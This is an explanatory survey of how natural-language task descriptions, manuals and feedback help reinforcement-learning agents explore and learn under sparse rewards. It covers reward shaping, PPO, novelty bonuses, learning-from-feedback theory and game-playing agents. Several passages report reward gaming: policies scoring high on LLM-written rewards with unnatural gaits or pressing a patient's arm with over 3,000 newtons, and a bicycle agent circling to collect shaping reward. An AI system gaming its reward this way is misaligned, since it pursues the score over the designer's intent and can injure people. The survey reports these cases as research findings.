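# How natural-language task descriptions help reinforcement-learning agents explore and learn goals

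## Why agents get stuck without reward, and where words can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Researchers use this method to train game players, robots and language models. They brought natural language into the field because the score alone is often too little to learn from. A sentence such as "put the cup under the spout first" can contain information that an agent might otherwise need millions of trials to discover, provided that some part of the training system can use it.

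### A robot, a kitchen and one reward

Suppose a household robot in training receives a reward only when a cup of coffee is on the table. The *state* is the condition of the kitchen at one moment, including where the cup is, how the robot's arm is bent, and whether the coffee machine has water in it. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the coffee is on the table or time runs out.

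The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the expected *return*, which *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 500 steps away adds less than 1% of its value to the return.

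A reward that comes only at completion is called a sparse reward. It matches what the designer wants but gives the learner little information. At ten commands a second, a three-minute attempt contains 1,800 actions, yet a robot that does everything right until it drops the cup beside the table gets the same zero as one that moved its arm aimlessly the whole time.

### Why learning stalls

Many current methods are policy-gradient methods. After a batch of episodes, the software estimates an *advantage* for each action, meaning how much better the outcome was than predicted, and then changes the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. If every episode ends with zero reward, and the software has learned to predict zero, then every advantage is zero, so the weights do not change and the robot learns nothing. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) states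 that a policy that visits no rewarding state has zero gradient, however far it is from the best policy.

An agent can first succeed at a short task by chance, but the odds fall exponentially as the required sequence of actions grows. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for success, the arm learned to grasp a brick, and to stack one that started in its gripper, but it learned nothing when it had to do both.

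Agents that start from large pretrained networks can still get stuck this way when a task differs from those they learned. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model, a pretrained robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The test used 57 altered versions of tasks the policy had learned, with objects moved or goals changed, and the policy failed all 50 trials on 27 of them. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for success raised the success rate above zero on 10 of those 27 tasks and left the other 17 at zero. Success also fell to zero on three tasks that the policy had sometimes solved before.

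Some of the ten probably never had a true success rate of zero. A policy that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail 50 in a row about 60% of the time, and an agent can learn from even one rare success. This is a good reason to measure, in any such training run, what Kingetsu and colleagues call reward coverage, the share of tasks with at least one observed success. The average success rate can look high even when a third of the tasks have never produced a reward.

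### Why rewards for every step are hard to write

The obvious fix is reward shaping, which gives extra reward for partial progress. The coffee robot could get a small reward for touching the cup and a larger one for placing it under the spout. Popov and colleagues did this for the brick-stacking task, with 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for the finished stack. With only a reward for grasping, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It did so only after they added smooth terms that grew as the gripper neared the brick and as the held brick neared its place.

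Several earlier versions of the reward function failed. One led the arm to grip the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. With another, the arm would not stack because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With a third, the arm flipped the brick over because the code computed the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

Experts make these errors too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error. They also gave 30 experts a toy problem, a small grid in which an agent should stay fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty, and 53% wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. The typical mistake was to reward each situation according to how good it seemed by itself,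 although the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over time. In the coffee task, for example, a reward of 0.01 for every step spent holding the cup adds up to 18 over a full episode before discounting, while delivering it earns only 1. One mathematical form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but Booth and colleagues describe ad hoc shaping as typically unsafe in this respect.

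Language models can now write this code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 published methods into one framework. In a typical one, a model proposes a reward as a Python function, the software trains a policy on it, and the model revises the function based on the result. Such rewards typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmark scores, but it is less clear that high scores reflect good behavior. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

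### PPO, action noise and novelty bonuses

Three standard tools recur throughout this subject, often as the baseline that a language-based method has to beat.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a policy-update algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. It addresses a practical trouble: several updates on the same batch of episodes can change a policy so much that they wreck it. For each action PPO computes the ratio *r* of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With *A* for the advantage, it maximises the average of

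min( *r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A* )

where clip holds *r* within the given range and ε is typically 0.2. Once an update has made a good action 20% more likely, the objective offers nothing for pushing it further on that batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, clipping gave 0.82 and its absence gave −0.39. So PPO makes learning steadier. It finds nothing by itself, because with *A* at zero the clipped objective is as flat as any other.

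An agent explores by trying behaviour it does not yet prefer. The simplest way is to add random noise to its actions. A game-playing agent makes a random move a small fraction of the time, a robot adds random numbers to its motor commands, and many vision-language-action models receive noise inside the process that generates their movements. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Driven Exploration* that such noise often leaves the overall strategy unchanged. For example, a robot that wrongly reaches for the kettle will still reach for it when noise is added, but a centimetre further to the left.

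Novelty bonuses push exploration further by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They are a form of intrinsic reward, meaning the training system generates them itself. The best-known version is random network distillation (RND), introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). RND uses one network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers, and trains a second network on the agent's experience to predict those numbers. The bonus is the squared prediction error, which is small for scenes like those the agent has met often and large for new ones. Because the numbers being predicted are a fixed function of the observation, a television showing static does not keep the agent watching the way it would if the bonus were based on errors in predicting the next image.

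Burda and colleagues compared RND with plain PPO on six Atari games where rewards are rare. The mean score rose from 2,497 to 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, above the human average of 4,753, and from 0 to 1,859 on *Venture*. On *Pitfall!*, neither method found any positive reward. They also noted that RND handled short-term choices but rarely found a plan as long as the one needed to reach the last room of Montezuma's first level. That room is behind two locked doors, and an agent must save keys that it could spend sooner for an immediate reward. Later bonuses got further, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports completing the whole level. But when *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tuned several bonuses the same way on this game, an older one based on estimated visit counts did as well as the newer ones.

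The early evidence on pretrained robot policies is discouraging. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) computed an RND bonus from the policy's own visual and language features. The bonus rated an attempt at an unsolved task as more novel than an attempt at a solved one 81 to 89% of the time, but it did not help the policy solve the unsolved tasks. On 65 tasks that started with no successes, training with the bonus produced 3 successes in 1,156 episodes, and training without it produced 5 in 1,106. Each condition was run once, and the bonus was deliberately kept small. Jiang and colleagues also used RND as a baseline, and on their hard tasks it reached 10.5% success, compared with 13.3% for action noise.

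A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, whether or not they help with the task. An agent learning to serve coffee can earn the bonus by spilling coffee on the floor or putting a cup in the sink. The designer knows which unfamiliar states lead to a served cup, and could describe them in a sentence.

Methods that don't use natural language can also help agents that get stuck, so any claim that words made training succeed should be tested against them. Andrychowicz and colleagues replay a failed episode as if its actual outcome had been the goal, so an episode that leaves a cup on the counter becomes a successful example of putting it there. This needs an algorithm that can learn from old data under a changed goal, which standard PPO cannot do. Popov and colleagues solved the brick task with a success-only reward by starting episodes part-way along successful attempts.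 Kingetsu and colleagues had an automated teacher produce 50 demonstrations per task, after which all 27 previously failed tasks scored above zero. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) optimises a formal-logic specification of the task and reaches 87.67% on an unlocking task where PPO never succeeds.

### Text that states the task and text that informs

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) divides the field by whether the task requires the text. In *language-conditional* reinforcement learning, it does. If the robot must sometimes bring coffee and sometimes wash the cup, the kitchen looks the same in both cases, and only the instruction determines which behaviour earns the reward. In *language-assisted* reinforcement learning, the text is helpful but optional. The robot could discover for itself,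 with enough trial and error, that "the machine will not pour with an empty tank". One of the survey's own examples is the game advice that a key opens a door of the same colour.

The two overlap. A numbered recipe for coffee states the task in its last line, and the earlier lines are help.

The distinction changes what an experiment can prove. A robot with several possible tasks will fail without its instruction, but the failure shows only that it could not tell which task it had. Removing the remark about the water tank allows a fair comparison, because any difference in training time measures how much the remark helped.

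### Reward, subgoals and the policy's input

Text can enter training at three places, one of which is the reward. A program turns the designer's words into rewards, and the policy need not receive the words. Language models that write reward code fall into this category, as does *MARVL* (2026), which derives rewards for sparse-reward manipulation tasks from a vision-language model, a pretrained model that takes images and text and can score how well they match.

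Words can also be used to choose subgoals, telling the agent what to attempt next, such as "fill the tank" before "pour the coffee". Each subgoal has its own test of success. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model picks training goals for an agent in Craftax, a survival game on a grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it achieves the selected goal and nothing for anything else.

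A policy can also take text directly as input, which makes it a language-conditioned policy. Jiang and colleagues vary this text without changing the reward. Their reward depends on what the robot did, not on the wording it received, so any sentence that produces the right behaviour works, even an odd or ungrammatical one.

### Grounding

Which of these places will work depends on where the training system already has grounding, which Luketina and colleagues use to mean learning the correspondence between language and features of the environment. To an untrained network, "cup" is a list of numbers with no connection to the white object on the counter. The connection forms only when training adjusts the weights so that those numbers affect how the arm handles cups. In pure reinforcement learning, that adjustment comes from reward. An instruction therefore doesn't help an untrained coffee robot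 that gets no reward, because without reward there is no gradient, and the weights that process the sentence stay as random as the weights that move the arm.

A pretrained text encoder places "mug" close to "cup", so what the robot learns about one can carry over to the other, but it does not link either word to the robot's camera pixels or motors. The Craftax agent reads its goals through a frozen encoder of this kind. The language model that picks the goals is instructed not to assume that the agent can reason in language. The agent has to learn from interaction how the descriptions relate to what it observes and does.

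This is why text so often enters through the reward or the subgoals. A pretrained model outside the policy can interpret the text, so the policy itself can start untrained. Text in the policy's input can help before the first success only if the policy already has some grounding in language, as vision-language-action models do from their pretraining. Even then, the grounding is uneven. When Jiang and colleagues told a policy to "put the green container on the bottom rack", it picked the container up but failed to place it fully on the rack. It succeeded when they added the word "completely" to the instruction, without changing the policy's weights.

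When reward does arrive, a network can also learn its tasks without grounding the words in its instructions. A robot trained on five fixed instructions only needs to tell them apart, so five arbitrary codes would work as well as five sentences. Grounding matters when the robot receives a sixth instruction made of familiar words.

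## Choosing what to tell the agent: steps, goals or facts about the world

A designer who uses language in training can give the agent steps ("Put the cup under the spout, then press the button"), a goal ("Serve coffee") or a fact about the world ("The machine will not pour with an empty tank"). How much each of these reduces the agent's search depends on what the agent can already do with it.

### Counting attempts in a ten-step task

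Suppose a task takes ten actions in a row, with four choices for each, and only one sequence works. Every attempt starts from the same position, the reward comes only at the end, and the agent guesses at random until it first succeeds. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so the agent needs about that many attempts on average. If it never repeated a failed sequence, it would need about half as many, which is still far too many for a robot.

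If the agent instead receives a reward after every second correct action, it has to find five pairs of actions, each one out of 16 possibilities, which takes about 5 × 16 = 80 attempts. This assumes that the agent repeats the pairs it has already found and guesses only the next one. If it repeats each learned action only 90% of the time, it needs about 127 attempts. If it ignores the partial rewards and keeps guessing all ten actions, it needs the full million.

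A list of all ten steps leaves only one sequence to try, provided that the list is correct and the agent can understand and carry out every step. Each listed step divides the number of possible sequences by four, so a list with three blanks leaves 4^3 = 64. Vaguer text also helps. A warning that rules out one of the four actions at every step leaves 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, about an eighteenth of the original number.

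A meaningless label doesn't narrow the agent's search before its first success. If the designer calls the task "task 7", the agent still has 1,048,576 possible sequences to search. Without grounding, the full list of steps is no more useful to the agent than that label.

The name of a goal falls somewhere in between. "Serve coffee" is as useful as a list of steps to an agent that already knows how to make coffee or can work it out from the effects of its actions, but it doesn't help an agent that guesses at random.

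In real tasks, many sequences usually work, which makes blind search shorter than in this example. But one step in a recipe may take a robot hundreds of motor commands, so an agent that understands the recipe perfectly may still have a lot to learn.

### What written feedback is worth

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a general theory of such savings that covers text given after each attempt, such as a comment on what went wrong.

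In each round *t* the agent picks an action from a finite set and reads a piece of text about it. The action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. An action can be a whole solution, such as all ten steps at once. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned, which makes this a *bandit* problem, simpler than full reinforcement learning. The measure of failure is *regret*, the reward lost over *T* rounds compared with always taking the best action:

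Regret(*T*) = Σₜ ( best possible reward − expected reward in round *t* )

The agent reasons about hypotheses, each of which is a text η that describes the problem in enough detail to determine the reward r_η(*a*) of every action *a* and the feedback f_η(*a*) that the action tends to produce. The agent uses a *verifier* to check each hypothesis against the feedback it has read. The verifier is a function ℓ(*a*, *o*, η) that equals 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with feedback *o* on action *a*, and is positive otherwise. In one example, the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent bets on heads and reads "match", which rules out a probability of 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5.

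The difficulty of a problem depends on how quickly such eliminations determine the rewards. Xu and colleagues measure this with the *transfer eluder dimension*. Informally, this is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, before each action, two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but predict different rewards for that action.

In symbols, an action *a* is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

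Σᵢ ( E[ ℓ(*a*ᵢ, *o*, η) ] − ℓ_min(*a*ᵢ) ) ≤ ε², with *o* drawn from f_η′(*a*ᵢ),

also satisfies |r_η(*a*) − r_η′(*a*)| ≤ ε. Here ℓ_min(*a*ᵢ) is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves on the feedback η′ would generate, so the sum measures how badly η explains that feedback. The dimension, dim_TE, is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-transfer dependent on the ones before it.

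An older quantity, the eluder dimension, is the equivalent measure for learning from reward. Xu and colleagues prove that, after a constant rescaling of the verifier's loss, the new dimension is never larger than the old one, as long as the feedback lets the verifier distinguish hypotheses that differ in reward. The new dimension can also be much smaller. In their example, which closely resembles the ten-step task, a solution has *L* steps, each with *S* possibilities, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right.

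| Feedback after each attempt | Dimension grows in proportion to | With *S* = 4 and *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | *S*^*L* | 1,048,576 |
| Position of the first mistake | *S* × *L* | 40 |
| Correction of the first mistake | *L* | 10 |
| The full solution | a constant | a constant |

The gap between the first two rows grows exponentially with the number of steps, but closing it doesn't require text. A reward after every correct action would also bring the earlier count down to 10 × 4 = 40, because it shows the agent how far it got. Text has a clearer advantage in the third row, because the correction contains the right action and a score for a wrong action doesn't.

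Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that exploits informative feedback. It discards hypotheses that fit the feedback clearly worse than the best one. If a single action is optimal under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and acts on it. Its regret is at most of order

*T*^(3/4) × (log *N*)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

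up to logarithmic factors, where *N* is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. Because this grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the verifier's loss is a squared error, the exponent on *T* improves to 1/2.

The bound describes how difficulty scales, but it is a poor estimate of how many attempts an agent needs. Regret can't exceed *T*, so even without the bound's other factors, it is informative only when *T* is larger than the square of the dimension. For a dimension of 40, that means more than 1,600 rounds on a task an agent could solve in about 40. The dimension can also exaggerate the difficulty. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the agent needs only one round.

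The theory assumes that the agent can already interpret the feedback. The agent must include the true hypothesis among those it considers, know what rewards each hypothesis implies, and have the verifier. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. An untrained policy has no verifier, so it can't tell a correction from random text, and for random text the dimension is infinite.

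In the experiments, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the interpreting. HELiX collected more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than a baseline that prompted the model for one hypothesis and one action at a time. Xu and colleagues caution that it is still uncertain how well language models can propose plausible hypotheses from past interactions.

### Instructions and descriptions

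A designer who writes the text in advance can't correct the agent's mistakes and may not know which situations it will meet. For this case, *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which give information about the reward. An instruction is a partial policy because it specifies what to do only when the named action is available.

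Their setting is a mushroom hunt. A mushroom is green (worth 2), red (0) or blue (−2), and spotted (1), solid (0) or striped (−1). Its reward is the sum of the two values, so a spotted green mushroom is worth 3. Each patch holds three of the nine kinds, and the forager picks one. A guide who knows the values can see the first patch and sends one message before the forager visits *H* patches in all. The number *H* is the *horizon*, which stands for how long the forager will act without further help. The value of a message *u* is its average reward per patch:

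*U*(*u*) = (1/*H*) × *U*_present + (1 − 1/*H*) × *U*_future

The first term is the reward in the visible patch, and the second is the average reward over all possible patches. A forager who receives an instruction to pick a certain mushroom does so if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. A forager who receives a description assumes that the unmentioned features are worth zero on average, and nearly always picks the mushroom that looks best under that assumption.

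Take a first patch with a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom. For three possible messages, the model gives these values:

| Message | Reward in the first patch | Average reward in a later patch | Best of the three when *H* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2 to 8 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | 9 or more |

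The instruction is perfect for the first patch, but two thirds of later patches don't contain a spotted red mushroom. The message about green is useless at first, since there is nothing green to pick, but it is the most useful in the long run. Across all 84 possible first patches, Sumers and colleagues likewise found that instructions were better at short horizons and descriptions at long ones. Instructions did better relative to descriptions when there were more mushrooms to choose from, because a single feature then less often identifies the best one.

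They also tested whether people choose their words this way. After screening, 99 participants each chose one message from a menu for each of 28 tourists. Participants favoured instructions when a tourist would visit one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit two or four.

The researchers then gave these messages to simulated learners that also learned from reward. Learners with no message lost 12.14 points over 25 choices compared with perfect play. Those that took the messages literally lost 10.23, and those that also reasoned about why the speaker had chosen the message, given the speaker's horizon, lost 9.42.

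Reasoning about the speaker helped mostly with instructions, and slightly lowered the reward with descriptions. The instruction "Take the spotted green one" suggests that spots or greenness are valuable, and a learner that infers this can use it in patches without that mushroom. So a designer who can only give instructions may still get some generalisation if the learner treats them as evidence about the goal and not only as orders.

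A list of steps is enough for the coffee robot if the kitchen never changes. If someone moves the machine every night, or swaps it for one with a different button, a fact like "the cup must be under the spout before the coffee flows" stays useful for longer than the steps. This example goes beyond the result, because the mushroom hunt has no multi-step plans and the learner knows from the start what every word refers to. Sumers and colleagues leave sequential tasks and descriptions of how the agent's actions change the world to future work.

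### Two agents that learned with a manual

Game manuals contain a lot of that kind of text. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes an agent that used the official manual of the strategy game *Civilization II*, which has 2,083 sentences. A player controls about 18 units with about 15 possible actions each, which gives roughly 10^21 combinations per turn. The manual's advice includes building cities on grassland with a river running through it.

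Before each move, the agent played 500 simulated continuations of 20 steps on copies of the game. A neural network estimated the value of each action. One layer of the network picked the sentence of the manual most relevant to the situation and the action being considered. Another labelled each word in that sentence as describing an action, a state or neither. The last layer combined those words with features of the game, such as the terrain. The network was not given the meanings of the words. All its weights started at zero, and it adjusted them according to how the player's score compared with the opponent's at the end of each simulation.

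The agent won 53.7% of games against the built-in computer player within 100 steps. The best version without text won 26.1%. In full-length games, the win rates were 65.4% and 31.5%. These figures correct the team's 2011 papers, which reported higher win rates because a bug crashed the game more often when the agent was losing.

The researchers also ran the agent with the manual's words shuffled at random, and it still won 40.3% of games. About half of the improvement over the text-free version therefore didn't depend on meaningful sentences. That half probably came from the larger network that comes with a text input, so a comparison with "no text" alone can overstate the benefit of a language-based method. The other half, about 13 percentage points, is good evidence that the agent used the manual's meaning.

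The benefit came early in the game. An agent with access to the manual for only the first 50 steps won 53.3% of its games, almost the same as an agent that had it throughout. The manual is written for beginners and has little advice for later stages.

This agent could learn what the words meant because it had plenty of feedback. For each move, it made 180,000 simulated decisions and received a score for every simulation.

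*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used pretrained models to read the manual of an Atari game, so the policy itself never received any text. One model extracted passages that answered questions such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. A second model used these passages to answer yes or no to whether the player should hit a ghost to win. During training, a program added 5 to the reward when the player touched an object for which the second model had answered "yes", and subtracted 5 if the answer was "no".

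To make the reward sparse, the researchers withheld the score until the end of the game. They trained several standard algorithms with and without the manual. With the manual, PPO's average score over three runs rose from −23, which is close to the worst possible, to −8.1 in *Tennis*, and from 1.9 to 10.2 in *Breakout*. In *Ms. Pac-Man* it rose from 200 to 284, a small gain given a spread of about 65 points in each condition. The A2C result in *Breakout* is unreliable because one table lists the score with the manual as 14 and another lists it as −4.5, although the game has no negative scores.

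When the game gave its usual frequent rewards, the manual didn't raise the final score, though Wu and colleagues report that it made training faster. This fits the ten-step example, where extra signals along the way help most when the task provides none of its own.

The result depends on grounding that the researchers supplied. In these three games, the program read the objects' positions from the game's memory, using frames labelled by hand. The system found the objects in the images by itself only in a fourth game, *Skiing*, where it sometimes gave the wrong reward because it missed a flag or confused the skier with a tree.

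The agent gets only a single yes or no about each object from the manual, and a short Wikipedia text led to the same scores as the official manual. A person could write those few answers in a minute. The model answering the questions might also have known about ghosts in *Pac-Man* without any manual. Comparisons with hand-written answers, and with the same questions asked without a manual, would help show whether reading the manual made a difference. These games can also be learned from reward alone, unlike games designed to be impossible to win without reading.

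### What changed when language models could read and play

By 2023 a language model could play a game it had not been trained on by using a text about it. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 notes from the academic paper that introduced Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. The game came out after the model's training data ended. A program described the screen in words, and at every step the model answered nine questions, such as which actions had their requirements met, before choosing an action.

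GPT-4 earned an average reward of 12.3. DreamerV3, the best reinforcement-learning method at the time, earned 11.7 after a million training steps. That difference is within the noise, but on a score that gives more weight to rare achievements, GPT-4 reached 27.3% and DreamerV3 14.5%. PPO earned a reward of 4.2, and random network distillation 0.7.

Most of the system's reward came from the text. Without any notes, the same system earned 0.5, less than random play. With just a list of the actions and their requirements, it earned 8.2. When the researchers deleted only the fact that making a wooden pickaxe requires a nearby table, the reward fell to 9.4, because 11 later achievements depend on it. The model eventually found the missing requirement by trial and error, but it lost time. An agent guided by text may also neglect whatever the text leaves out. The model never placed a stone, an achievement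 that random exploration reaches easily, because the paper didn't present this as useful.

Reading helped small models much less in faster games. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 Atari games into written descriptions and had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters play them. Adding a manual summary or a recorded expert game to the prompt more than doubled scores on average, but the models stayed below 10% of human performance in over 90% of the scenarios. These models are now well behind the best, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do.

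A more recent approach uses the language model to write a simulator and a search algorithm to play the game. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five games played at random. The model wrote a Python program that computes the legal moves, the result of each move and the final payoffs. The researchers automatically turned the recorded games into tests, and the model revised the program until the tests passed or the budget ran out. A standard tree search then chose each move by simulating 1,000 continuations in the program.

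This agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the study. Both players had the same rules and sample games, so the gain came from how the agent used the text. In the ten-step task, a correct simulator would let the agent make its million attempts in software before it moved. Facts about the world can therefore replace a list of steps if the agent knows the goal and can use those facts to plan.

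Like the verifier in the theory of Xu and colleagues, the tests catch a misreading of the rules before the agent acts on it, but only if the error shows up in the recorded games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) states explicitly that search can start at once, with no further training, as long as the program has the right rules. In gin rummy, whose scoring is complicated, the program by Lehrach and colleagues failed more than a fifth of the tests on new games even after 500 calls to the language model. It still did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly, but mainly because Gemini played gin rummy badly.

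## Rewarding progress through an instruction

In the ten-step task, a reward after every second correct action cut the search from about a million attempts to about 80. A program can give rewards like these if it can judge how far the agent has followed a written instruction. This goes wrong if the agent can get more reward by collecting the extra rewards than by finishing the task, or if the program gives false positive rewards, which are rewards for behaviour that only resembles what the instruction describes.

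### Paying for progress without changing the goal

In a 1998 experiment described in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

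Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in the score. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its normal reward plus

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γ Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the coffee robot starts in a state with potential −0.2. The potential is 0.1 once it holds the cup, 0.5 once the cup is under the spout, and 0.8 once the cup is full. With no discounting (γ = 1), the rewards for these three moves are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. They add up to 1.0, the last potential minus the first, because the formula adds each potential in between once and subtracts it once, a cancellation called *telescoping*. If the robot puts the cup back down, it loses the 0.3 it earned by picking it up,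 so it gains nothing by repeatedly picking the cup up and putting it down.

The same cancellation works with discounting. Over an episode of *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

Σₜ γ^*t* ( γ Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ) ) = γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀)

The first term on the right depends on where the episode ends, so it could still favour some policies over others. The usual remedy, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. In the coffee example, the extra reward for the final step is then 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the extra rewards total 0.2 whether the coffee ends up on the table or on the floor. Every policy's return from this starting state rises by the same 0.2, so the best policy doesn't change.

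The argument also holds for each decision along the way. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the equation

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

where *R* is the normal reward, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γ Φ(*s*′) on the right, gives

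*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[ *R* + *F*(*s*, *s*′) + γ max ( *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′) ) ]

This is the same equation for the task with the extra reward, except that *Q* − Φ replaces *Q*. The extra reward therefore lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the action with the highest value doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of bonus for individual moves is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer can assume nothing about the task. The same paper corrects a common claim that going round in a circle never earns a net bonus. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still at a potential of −0.2 earns a bonus of 0.002 at every step. Over an infinite number of steps, the discounted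 bonuses would total 0.2, the same constant that every other policy receives.

### Why a safe bonus can still fail to help

This guarantee has a drawback for an agent that has never succeeded. Klassen notes that the shift by Φ(*s*) applies to every policy, including bad ones. The value of an action and the average value of its state both fall by Φ(*s*), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. If the agent never reaches the goal and the software predicts returns perfectly, every advantage is still zero and the policy still learns nothing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the potential is zero at the end of an episode, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. Its method gives up the strict guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

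In practice the bonus can help because the predictions are imperfect. Early in training, the software predicts a return of about zero everywhere, so the 0.3 for picking up the cup is better than predicted and the policy shifts towards picking up cups. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for some algorithms the bonus has exactly the same effect as starting with different value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, which speeds up learning if it is right but can slow it down a great deal if it is wrong, even though the best policy is unchanged.

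The theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the current state, but a score for following an instruction usually depends on what the agent did earlier, such as whether a robot standing beside the coffee machine has already pressed the button. Designers can solve this by treating the record of past states or actions as part of the state. This doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the kitchen works the same way whatever the record contains. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. The software that predicts returns should also receive this record. Without it, two situations that look identical can lead to different bonuses, and the software can only treat the difference as noise.

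### LEARN: comparing words with button presses

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) built a potential from free-form English. Their system, LEARN, predicts whether an agent's recent actions fit a description such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

The researchers cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recordings of people playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards. They then paid online workers to write the instructions they would give a friend for playing as shown in each clip. After removing generic remarks such as "Good game!", the researchers had 6,870 descriptions, many with spelling mistakes.

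LEARN represents the player's behavior as an *action-frequency vector*, which lists the share of time steps spent on each of the game's 18 possible actions. If a player spends six steps out of ten moving left, three jumping left and one doing nothing, the vector contains 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and fifteen zeros.

A neural network takes such a vector and a description, and outputs the probabilities that they are related and unrelated. For related examples, the researchers paired each description with actions from its own clip. For unrelated ones, they paired actions with a description of another clip, or a description with random frequencies. The training set had 160,000 pairs.

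When a new agent trains, LEARN computes the frequencies of all its actions so far in the episode and compares them with the instruction. The potential is

Φ = *p*(related) − *p*(unrelated)

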